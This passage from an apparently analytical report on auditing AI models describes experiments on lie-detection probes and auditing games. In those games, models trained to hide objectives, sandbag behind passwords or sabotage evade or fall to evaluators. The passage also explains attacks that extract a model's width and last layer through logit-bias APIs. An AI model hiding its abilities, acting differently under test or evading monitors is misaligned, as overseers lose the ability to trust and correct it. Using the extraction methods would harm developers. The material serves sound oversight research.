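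Probes that received only the classifier's yes-or-no answer scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or how many queries they used. Adding the logit raised the average by 0.08, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps details of the input that later layers discard. With all of these, the average was about 0.69, well above chance but far from reliable. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier.

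The value of each level of access depended on how carefully the developer cheated. When Goyal and colleagues chose the substitute input without matching its confidence to the original's, the logit alone was enough to detect the substitution almost perfectly. A more careful developer could invent activations as well as answers, although faking several layers consistently is harder. An evaluator with the weights could avoid the problem by rerunning the query.

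### Detecting lies

The third task used real language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The models judged whether simple statements were true, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city, and some had been told to deceive the user. The probe had to tell the lies from the honest replies. The table shows the average AUROC for the largest probe.

| Information and number of transcripts | Mistral | Gemma | Llama | Qwen | Average |
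|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, 100 | 0.614 | 0.791 | 0.688 | 0.697 | 0.698 |
| Text only, 3,000 | 0.798 | 0.925 | 0.877 | 0.855 | 0.863 |
| Text and log-probabilities, 3,000 | 0.883 | 0.932 | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.904 |
| The same plus one hidden layer, 100 | 0.849 | 0.930 | 0.936 | 0.983 | 0.924 |
| The same plus one hidden layer, 3,000 | 0.961 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.996 | 0.981 |

On average, 100 transcripts with access to one hidden layer gave a slightly higher score than 3,000 transcripts without hidden-layer access (0.92 against 0.90). This advantage comes mostly from Qwen. Gemma's scores were practically equal, and for Mistral the extra transcripts helped more than the hidden layer. A fixed rule for trading data against access would therefore be wrong for at least some models.

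Nearly all the benefit of access to the model's internals came from the layer closest to the output, which added 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The text-only scores probably understate what an evaluator could do without access to the model's internals. The probe received a compressed count of the words in each query and reply, so it couldn't look up whether Bishkek is a city. Because the honest replies in this dataset are correct and the lies are incorrect, a person with an encyclopedia could separate them almost perfectly from the text. The experiment is more informative about claims the evaluator can't check, such as a model's statements about its own intentions.

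The activations may also have made the task too easy. Goyal and colleagues hid the instruction to deceive from the probe, but the language model had processed it before replying. They acknowledge that the activations could therefore contain traces of the instruction as well as of the lie.

This would help explain why the probes did so much worse on unfamiliar lies, where their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and all the data. The new lies included denying knowledge to a user who announced a harmful purpose, and deliberately choosing the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question for such a user. For the wrong answers, Llama's score was 0.57 with text and log-probabilities but 0.49, no better than guessing, with all the hidden layers. Training on more transcripts also made the probes with hidden layers slightly worse on new kinds of lie, probably because they fitted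 the original kind too closely.

Internals can still help detect unfamiliar lies. Full access did better than text alone in all eight combinations of model and new lie type for which Goyal and colleagues report both scores. For Qwen's denials of knowledge, it raised the score from 0.63 to 0.87. But an evaluator would not know in advance whether a probe would work that well or fail completely.

When lies are rare, even a probe with a very high AUROC can raise far more false alarms than it catches lies. A probe that catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies could have an AUROC of about 0.99. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, then in 100,000 replies the probe would catch 95 of the 100 lies and wrongly flag 4,995 honest replies.

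### How far small experiments apply to large models

The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks take five numbers as input and have 865 parameters. The largest fairness probes had about 200,000, making them more than 200 times the size of the model they were auditing. In the lie-detection task, which used language models, the probes were roughly a million times smaller than the models. The finding that computing power matters for fairness audits may not hold when the model is so much larger than the probe.

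The fairness probe was also trained on 1,155 other classifiers whose gaps were already known, and no evaluator has a thousand frontier models with known faults to use in the same way. Probe size is also a narrow measure of computing power. METR's team used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts at OpenAI, and these experiments don't estimate what that kind of computing could replace.

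Goyal and colleagues say that other methods might do better with the same resources, and that their curves do not represent every audit. Their more general conclusion, that the most useful resource depends on the question, seems safe. The fairness result follows from the definition of a fairness gap, and a bare yes-or-no answer would be just as easy to substitute in a much larger model.

### The search for a hidden objective

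In an auditing game, which tests people instead of probes, one group gives a model a flaw and others try to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had four teams investigate the same language model. *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* describes how Marks and his colleagues had trained the model to exploit biases in reward models, the automatic systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so.

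*AuditBench*, a benchmark for comparing audit tools, reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed was the only one limited to an API. This is consistent with deeper access helping, but it is one failure by one team. If access had made no difference and one team had failed by chance, the API team would have been the one to fail one time in four.

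Anthropic later repeated the training on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and published the resulting model with its training data. Black-box attempts to expose the new model's objective also failed. This replicates the finding that the task is difficult, but not the comparison between teams with different access.

A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but AI agents can start fresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that Anthropic's agents also uncovered hidden goals in test models. Sheshadri and colleagues used the same idea to compare tools over thousands of runs.

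### The search for deliberate underperformance

A model that sandbags, or hides its abilities during a test, could lead an evaluator to call it safe when it is not. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests. It trained some models to do worse than they could unless the input contained a secret password, so a referee could confirm that they still had the ability. It also gave some models odd habits to attract suspicion. A blue team of similar size received the weights of all five and had to identify the underperforming ones. It did not know how the red team had trained them, but it could compare them with a smaller model it knew to be honest.

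In a practice game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two underperforming models in 40 person-hours and flagged none of the honest ones. In the final game, which was much harder, the team could read transcripts, try different prompts and train probes on activations for the first 160 person-hours, but could not train the models or use gradients. For another 80 person-hours, it could also fine-tune the models. The percentages below are the team's estimates of the probability that each model was underperforming.

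| Model | What it did | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but used many double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes changed language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest copy of the small comparison model, with extra layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

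The team classified one of the five models correctly before fine-tuning and two afterwards, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. The estimates may be somewhat exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% for an underperforming model and at most 50% for an honest one. Even so, the team made real mistakes, such as its confidence after the first phase that only Cedar was fit for deployment.

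Cedar was hard to catch because the red team had trained it to imitate a real weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. Probes of Cedar's internals gave clearly raised scores for deception. The blue team ignored these scores because probes also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, and the team had no good way to tell those habits from deception.

Fine-tuning was more successful. The team trained four of the five models on a single correct answer from a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus, and checked whether their other answers improved. It had no time to train the fifth, Yew. Cedar improved sharply on many tests. But Baobab, which was honest, also gained 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions, so the team kept suspecting it. The team also had no time to try this on the hacking exercises. Taylor and colleagues found afterwards that one example would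 have raised Oak's score there by about 35 points, which would probably have exposed it.

Going from one correct answer to two is weak evidence that deeper access helps, especially since the same team had extra time with the same models. Training on one example from the relevant test restored the full performance of both underperforming models, which is a stronger result. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be may therefore not need to decide whether it was underperforming on purpose. The training also requires only fine-tuning access, not a copy of the weights.

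However, the method needs correct answers to train on. An evaluator of the most capable model has no stronger model to supply them, and open-ended research tasks may have no clearly correct answer. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model locked with a password may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for its own reasons. Training on examples from a different test worked for Cedar but not for Oak, which underperformed on only one kind of task.

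The game's rules also limit what can be concluded about the probes, because the red team was not allowed to train its models specifically to defeat tools that read activations. A dishonest developer could do so. The two games also involved only ten models in total and one blue team, too few to give reliable detection rates.

### When extra access does not help

Extra access could leave evaluators worse off, even though they can in principle ignore it, because they have limited time and have to decide which results to trust. AuditBench contains the largest test of whether extra access helps. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then used either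 a milder or a stronger method to teach each model not to confess.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 52% and 58%. They had another AI model write many varied prompts and collected the target's responses, without using the target's internals.

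Tools that read or changed activations helped on the easiest models, raising the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it slightly. Steering the models towards honesty was especially unhelpful, reducing the overall success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

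Access to internals helped more in some individual cases. With chat alone, the agent detected one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. A tool that breaks activations into recognisable topics raised this to 8, and another that describes activations in plain language raised it to 14, but two black-box tools raised it to 15. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, no tool that used internals helped, while one black-box tool succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another.

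These results depend heavily on the agent. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when Sheshadri and colleagues used it, and it often failed to recognise useful evidence. For example, one tool correctly pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed that the model was cheating on its tests. A more capable agent might learn much more from the same activations. But all the main results come from versions of one base model, and the narrow training that created the behaviours may have left unusually clear traces in its activations. Flaws that arise gradually during ordinary training could be harder to find from activations.

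Knowing what to look for can matter as much as access to internals. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that black-box audits missed a planted loyalty unless the auditors knew whom it favoured. It also matters whether a model conceals its behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But those models had not been trained to conceal their behaviour, so the task was easier than the one the blue team faced with Cedar.

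The black-box tools that succeeded in AuditBench need more access than a public chatbot provides. The best one had the model continue plain text without the usual user and assistant markers. The other two had the model write the user's next message, or let the agent write the beginning of the model's answer. All three use only text input and output, so they count as black-box access. But a developer could also call an ordinary chat window black-box access, which would leave out the most effective tools in the benchmark.

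## Protecting the model while outsiders test it

Developers often cite security as a reason to limit outside access. An interface built for evaluators could reveal a model's design, its training data or the weak points in its safeguards, and in the worst case let someone steal the weights. Test ports on chips have exposed encryption keys in a similar way. But the risk varies greatly among the interface's functions, and researchers have measured some of it.

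### What token scores reveal about a model's design

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary customers could extract part of a commercial model through its API. The attack uses the model's last layer. This layer takes the hidden vector, a list of h numbers that the model has computed from the prompt, and turns it into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The length of the list, h, is the model's width. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the widths of Meta's early LLaMA models range from 4,096 to 8,192, so there are many more scores than numbers in the hidden vector.

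Suppose a toy model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, and its last layer turns the hidden vector (a, b) into the scores a, b, a + b and 2a + b. The vector (1, 2) gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, and (3, 1) gives 3, 1, 4 and 7. An outsider sees four scores, but the last two always follow from the first two, so only two numbers can vary freely, which reveals the width.

In a real model, the last layer multiplies the hidden vector g by a matrix of weights W, which has one row per token and h columns:

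z = Wg

If an attacker collects the score vectors for n prompts as the columns of a matrix Q, then Q = WH, where the columns of H are the n hidden vectors. The rank of a matrix is the number of its columns that aren't sums of multiples of earlier columns. Since W has only h columns, the rank of Q grows with each new prompt only until it reaches h. Rounding errors add slight variation in other directions, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop in how much the scores vary from one independent direction to the next. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047.

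No company let customers see all the scores. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bias B to the scores of tokens they chose. An attacker could push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a reference token R. If y is the log-probability that the API returns, the original difference in scores is

z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

To attack a model of width h, the attacker needs scores for slightly more than h tokens on slightly more than h prompts. For a width of 2,048, at four scores per query, that is 2,048 × 2,048 / 4, or about a million queries. Carlini and colleagues report that finding the width of OpenAI's babbage model took fewer than four million queries and cost $2, and that extracting its whole last layer cost $12. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 cost $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the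 last layers of those two models would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so. OpenAI had approved the tests in advance and confirmed that the widths were right.

The stolen layer is only a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, the equivalent layer has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, about 0.4% of the total. The attacker recovers W only up to an unknown transformation, and the method can't continue to the next layer because the earlier calculations are not linear. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer.

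Their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), describes what the companies changed. After a 90-day disclosure period, Google modified its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted queries that combined a bias with log-probabilities, which makes the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never let customers set a bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

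OpenAI had already removed a related function in 2023, when it stopped returning log-probabilities for text written by the customer. Evaluators could use that function to measure how likely the model was to give a particular dangerous reply. Removing it may make sense for anonymous customers, but a separate endpoint for evaluators could keep it.

Later work suggests that such restrictions don't hide a model's design completely. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, tested an attack that needs only the log-probability of the token the model produces. The attacker sends strings of odd characters, which make the next token hard to predict, and samples that token up to a million times for each string. The scores of tokens that turn up for most of the strings go into a table, and the attacker estimates the table's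 rank. The attacker also measures how long the model takes to process long prompts. That time grows roughly with Lℓ²h, where L is the number of layers, ℓ is the prompt's length and h is the model's width, so an attacker who knows the width can estimate the number of layers.

Ellis and colleagues tested the attack on 32 open models but not on a closed commercial one. Its estimates of width were off by 23% on average. For models with at least three billion weights, its estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%. The attack typically needed around 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million, and it cost 12 to 190 times as much as the earlier method. A competitor probably wouldn't pay that much for such rough estimates, though it might for exact figures.

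Log-probabilities can also reveal hidden prompts. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) used them to raise the share of hidden prompts recovered exactly from 17% to 60% in one test. This is less of a concern when evaluators have access to log-probabilities than when customers do, because an evaluator usually needs the system prompt anyway and can ask for it.

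### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy much of what a model can do, without learning anything about its design, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. Companies legitimately use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but others can distill those models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 700 exchanges per account, so a single account may not stand out.

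Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Raw chains of thought are therefore valuable to competitors as well as evaluators. Anthropic also lists security research programmes, along with educational and start-up accounts, among the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, and it now checks applicants more strictly.

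Companies can monitor traffic for signs that someone is copying the model. A single query may look harmless, but *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that weak signals can add up over many requests. But according to *Caliber* (2026), companies can't reliably tell copying from legitimate heavy use, because the two overlap in volume and content. An audit that sends thousands of similar prompts could easily look like distillation.

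Another defence is to alter the answers slightly so that they make poor training material. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) found that whether one such defence counts as effective depends on how many queries the attacker can make, what other data they have and how they use the API. Libon and colleagues warn that a vaguely specified defence can create a false sense of security. Altering the answers would also be a poor choice for an evaluator's endpoint, since the evaluator would be measuring the altered answers.

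### How outside access could go wrong

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set up a taskforce on these risks with Google's support. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rated how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of risk. They drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including staff from AI companies and evaluators. The table shows some of the ratings.

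| Access | Theft of the model | Learning how to build a similar one | Tampering with the model | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | Not applicable | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Medium | Low | High |
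| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that every kind of access carries some risk and that changing internals carries the most. They call the risk ratings indicative, and two of the ratings look too broad for designing an interface. "Reading internals" covers both weights and activations, but copying the weights gives someone the whole model, while activations reveal it only indirectly. The high rating for tampering assumes that a change affects everyone who later uses the model, which isn't true if an evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy that the developer then deletes.

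Most of the taskforce's real-world examples are unrelated to evaluation, such as the case of a former Google employee charged with stealing trade secrets. The closest case involves research access. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers the LLaMA files, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Almost every test that evaluators ask for can run without giving them a copy of the model.

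Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, rate threats to remote evaluations on two five-point scales. The first covers the attacker's capacity, from hobbyists to the best-funded state campaigns, and the second covers how far the threat depends on intent to cause harm. Espionage by a foreign state and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use, are at the top of both scales. A contractor with a grudge scores low on capacity but high on intent. An access key accidentally posted online is at the bottom of both.

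Neither analysis estimates how often these things happen, but the accidental cases are easy to guard against. The RUSI taskforce recommends credentials that expire automatically, hardware security keys and a checklist for ending access. It considers stolen credentials and access that outlasts its purpose to be problems at every level, so these measures are worth having even if evaluators can only send prompts.

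### What evaluators need to keep secret

Evaluators have secrets too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the problem with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. There is a privacy problem if the two sets overlap. If P_E and R_M are the corresponding sets for the evaluator's secrets and the owner's needs, a mutual privacy problem exists when

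P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The evaluator may need activations that the owner wants to protect. The owner may want to watch the evaluator's queries to check that they stay within the agreed limits, but the queries contain the test questions, which the evaluator may want to keep secret.

Leaked test questions can end up in a later model's training data, and questions about weapons or hacking may be dangerous in themselves. Even a general description of the method can help a developer improve a score without improving what the test is supposed to measure. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars had software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and runs the model itself.

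Having to send test questions through a developer's API has already restricted testing. For this reason, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private ones. Some developers offer not to store certain customers' queries, but an evaluator may be unable to check that they keep this promise.

Secrecy can also make an audit worse. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get much of the same benefit from better access and more information about the model, without giving up their independence. That seems right for most tests, although it makes evaluators more dependent on the documents they receive. Secrecy also makes distillation harder to detect,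 since a developer that can't read an evaluator's queries can't look for patterns in them. The developer and evaluator could instead agree on a maximum number of queries.

### Contracts, vetted staff and supervised rooms

The cheapest protection is a contract with an evaluator whose staff the developer has vetted. The RUSI taskforce suggests security assessments before access, deadlines for reporting a breach and a duty to destroy data afterwards. Tlaie and Farrell add training with simulated breaches and clear penalties, and warn that confidentiality terms should not weaken protection for whistleblowers. A contract gives people reasons to behave well, but it can't retrieve a leaked file. It also doesn't keep either side's information secret from the other or provide proof about the test.

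Legal agreements are probably enough for some functions. Bucknall and colleagues think they could plausibly deal with leaks through log-probabilities. The attack by Carlini and colleagues needs a very large number of unusual queries, and an evaluator who sent them under its own name would risk its business. However, the taskforce's proposed ban on "distillation-style" logging needs care, because evaluators have to keep transcripts so that others can check their results.

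A supervised room on the developer's premises offers more protection. Evaluators can work with raw transcripts, activations or even weights on machines with no outside connection, and the developer controls what leaves the room. Tlaie and Farrell prefer this format but think it is currently unfeasible, mainly because governments might treat foreign inspectors as a threat to their sovereignty. That objection applies to compulsory inspections across borders. Voluntary visits are possible, as METR's team showed when it worked at OpenAI's offices by agreement in 2026.

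Rooms also require evaluators to travel and the developer to provide staff and space for as long as the work lasts. The evaluators' questions are poorly protected because they run on the developer's machines. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who could see both the model and the tests and pass on only what each side needs to know. This requires no new technology, but both sides would have to trust the intermediary, and developers would have to give up some control. The intermediary would also become an attractive target for thieves if it held models from several companies.

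### Sending the evaluator's code to the model

A developer can run an evaluator's program on its own servers and return the results, so the evaluator never sees the model's weights. This protects the model well but gives the evaluator's methods almost no protection, because the developer can see the program. In one proposal that Bucknall and colleagues examined, the developer has to read and approve every line.

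Protecting the model also requires control over what the program returns, because a malicious program could send out the weights in small pieces. Tlaie and Farrell recommend limiting bandwidth for this reason. If the interface returned at most one gigabyte a day, a thief would need more than two years to copy the largest Llama 3.1 model, which is 810 gigabytes.

Such a limit would affect some tests much more than others. A gigabyte holds roughly 250 million tokens of text, more than most evaluators could use in a day. It holds one layer's activations for only 50,000 tokens, if the layer has 10,000 activations of two bytes each. If the program instead applies a probe on the developer's servers and returns a four-byte score per token, a gigabyte covers 250 million tokens. But a limit on volume can't protect a secret that takes up little space, such as the width of the model or a training technique.

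### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't read. It could hide the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer at the same time. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works as follows:

1. The enclave starts from a software image that anyone can inspect, and creates a pair of encryption keys.
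2. The processor signs an attestation, a statement of which image is running and which public key belongs to it. Both sides check this before sending anything.
3. The developer encrypts the model for that key, and the evaluator does the same with the test questions and code.
4. The enclave decrypts them, runs the test in a sealed-off area and releases one overall result.
5. The processor signs a second attestation that links the result to digital fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions. A public log stores it.

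The public can then verify that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test without seeing the weights or the questions. This does not verify that customers later receive the same model.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no graphics processors, and tested a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. A hundred thousand tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without the enclave, and $0.12 on the graphics processor. Most of the slowdown thus came from the lack of a graphics processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expected a better version to cost about five times as much as normal use.

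Fitting the model into memory also required compressing it. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions on a general knowledge test correctly, while a less compressed version outside the enclave scored 58.9%. An evaluator who wants to know the limits of a model's abilities can't ignore a gap that large.

Newer hardware has removed much of this problem. Nvidia's recent graphics processors can run as part of an enclave. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4% to 8% loss in throughput, the amount of text produced per second, on Nvidia's H100. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of only 1% to 3% on the newer B200 with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the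 technology. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a larger slowdown for users waiting for an answer, from about 21% for one model to 30% for another.

These figures differ partly because some of the overhead is a fixed delay each time the main processor sends work to the graphics processor. Prompts sent together share that delay. *EnclaveX* (2026) likewise found on Nvidia's H200 that the overhead fell as batches and prompts grew. Large batches suit audits, which often run thousands of prompts and don't need instant replies. A test that normally takes ten hours would take about 10.3 hours with a 3% loss of throughput and 16.7 hours with a 40% loss. None of these benchmarks measured an audit that reads activations or searches with gradients, so the slowdown for these deeper tests is less certain.

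Tlaie and Farrell wrote in 2025 that enclaves were the most promising technical protection, but that nobody knew whether they could handle models with billions of weights. Later measurements show that enclaves can handle models of up to 30 billion weights on graphics processors, and Chrapek and colleagues ran a model with 70 billion weights in enclaves on ordinary processors. The largest models need many processors working together, which adds encrypted traffic between them.

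Both sides still have to trust the company that makes the secure hardware. Researchers have broken enclaves, including through side channels. An audit could run on hardware from several makers so that the result doesn't depend on trusting any one of them, but each extra enclave is another place from which the model could leak. An enclave also doesn't protect secrets that the model's answers reveal. If it returned complete score vectors, an attacker could still calculate the model's width.

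The single result is safer but much less informative, like the signature of a chip's built-in self-test. An evaluator may see that a model failed 3% of the questions, but not which ones or why. The successful investigations of hidden behaviour mostly depended on reading answers and using them to choose the next question. Enclaves are therefore better suited to fixed benchmarks than to open-ended investigations. An earlier pilot described by Bucknall and colleagues was also limited to benchmarks, and the evaluator had to see the model's architecture.

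### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In an audit, the developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights without disclosing them. The evaluator then sends test questions, and the developer runs the model and returns the answers with a proof that the committed weights produced them. The evaluator can check the proof without seeing the weights, and neither side has to trust a hardware maker.

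The obstacle to using these proofs is speed. Schnabl and colleagues describe one proof system as "orders of magnitude slower" than their approach. If a proof made a test a thousand times slower, one hour of work would take about six weeks. Tlaie and Farrell say it is not yet clear how these methods scale to the most advanced language models. They are more pessimistic about homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, and consider it far from ready for modern language models.

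The two auditing systems of this kind that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed also let the developer see the whole audit, so they protect only the developer's secrets. The proof shows only that the score was calculated correctly, so a developer that had trained its model on the test questions could produce a valid proof of a meaningless score.

### Weighing the companies' objection

Security concerns are a weak reason to withhold log-probabilities from a vetted evaluator. The known attacks reveal a model's width, part of its last layer or a rough estimate of its size, and they require many unusual queries. Security concerns are also a weak reason to refuse ordinary answers in bulk, because competitors have already collected millions of those through customer accounts.

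The objection is much stronger for raw weights, large volumes of activations, and access to a helpful-only model from the evaluator's own computers. A thief who gets the weights keeps them permanently, and stolen login details for a helpful-only model could be dangerous within hours. But developers can usually protect these without refusing the test, by keeping the weights on their own servers, returning probe scores instead of activations, and running the most dangerous versions in a supervised room. Raw chains of thought are an intermediate case. Competitors want them, but four companies shared them with METR in 2026, so they evidently considered the risk manageable.

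The first recommendation on the web page for RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. This is notable because RUSI is a defence institute and Google supported the project, although the taskforce also included evaluators, who benefit from wider access.

Technical protections help least with documents and interviews. An evaluator who has read how a company trains its models will still know it if they later work for a competitor, and the taskforce rates training data as a high risk for this kind of copying. Developers can limit how many people see such material and where they read it, but beyond that they must rely on contracts and the evaluators' discretion.

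## Checking that the tested model is the one in use

An audit can mislead the public in two ways. The public may be using a different model from the one tested, because the developer supplied a special version for the audit or changed the product afterwards. Or the model may be the same, but detect the test and behave differently during it. Checking the model's identity would catch only the first problem. Volkswagen's diesel cars had the second. The cars tested in the laboratory were the same as those on sale, but their software cut pollution only during the official test.

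### Comparing answers with a reference

Some companies that resell access to models appear to substitute other ones. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 services that sell unofficial access to leading models, often in countries where the developers do not offer it. The services' addresses appeared in 187 research papers. Zhang and colleagues compared answers from 24 endpoints, run by three of the services, with answers from known models, and 11 endpoints failed the check. On a set of medical exam questions, the resold versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 37% right, against 84% for the official one. A match with a different model is evidence of substitution but not proof, and an endpoint that passes may switch models later.

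Resellers substitute models to save money. A developer under audit might instead want to show evaluators a safer model than the one it sells. Evaluators can look for both kinds of substitution in the same way.

A single answer reveals little, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare many answers from the endpoint with many from a reference copy of the model. They take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token. If x and x′ are two answers from the reference, y and y′ are two from the endpoint, and k is the number of matching positions, the distance between the two models is

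D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E means the average over many pairs. If both sources run the same model, mixed pairs match as often as the others, and D is zero apart from chance. Suppose every answer is a single word, and the reference says "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise, while the endpoint says each half the time. Two reference answers match 68% of the time, two endpoint answers 50%, and a mixed pair 50%, so D is 0.68 + 0.50 − 1.00, or 0.18. To find out how large D can get by chance, the evaluator can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate it.

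With 25 prompts, about ten answers to each, and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected altered models 77.4% of the time in the median case. The alterations included compressing the weights and adding a hidden watermark to the text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and flagged 11. One or two false alarms would be expected if all 31 were faithful copies. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

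A provider can weaken this test by using a different model for only some of the answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the test did no better than chance when a compressed model wrote one answer in five. Honest providers also make the test harder to interpret, because they use different temperatures and other settings that they rarely document.

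*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) deals with both problems by scoring each answer separately. The evaluator runs the claimed model on the answer and calculates how surprising the text is compared with the model's typical output. Changing the settings makes the whole batch more or less surprising, so the test first finds the temperature that best fits the batch. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising, since another model probably wrote at least some of them.

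On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, 200 requests were enough to detect it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, including an adapted version of the one by Gao and colleagues, detected nothing in the main comparison once they had to allow for the same range of honest settings. But the new test detected one substitute at most 7% of the time, even when that substitute wrote a quarter of the answers. The substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform and giving long answers. This is worrying for audits because an evaluator will often need to tell a model from its recent update.

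Repeated checks also produce more false alarms. If each check has a 5% false alarm rate, twelve independent monthly checks have a 46% chance of flagging an honest provider at least once. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look before anyone accuses the provider.

Log-probabilities give a stronger signal than text. Cai and colleagues think these values can reveal even compression or a minor update, although they also shift slightly between processors and software. Repeating the provider's calculation gives an even stronger signal. *DiFR* (2025) points out that generating text becomes nearly deterministic if the provider and the evaluator share the seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. An evaluator with the weights can then check the answer almost token by token.

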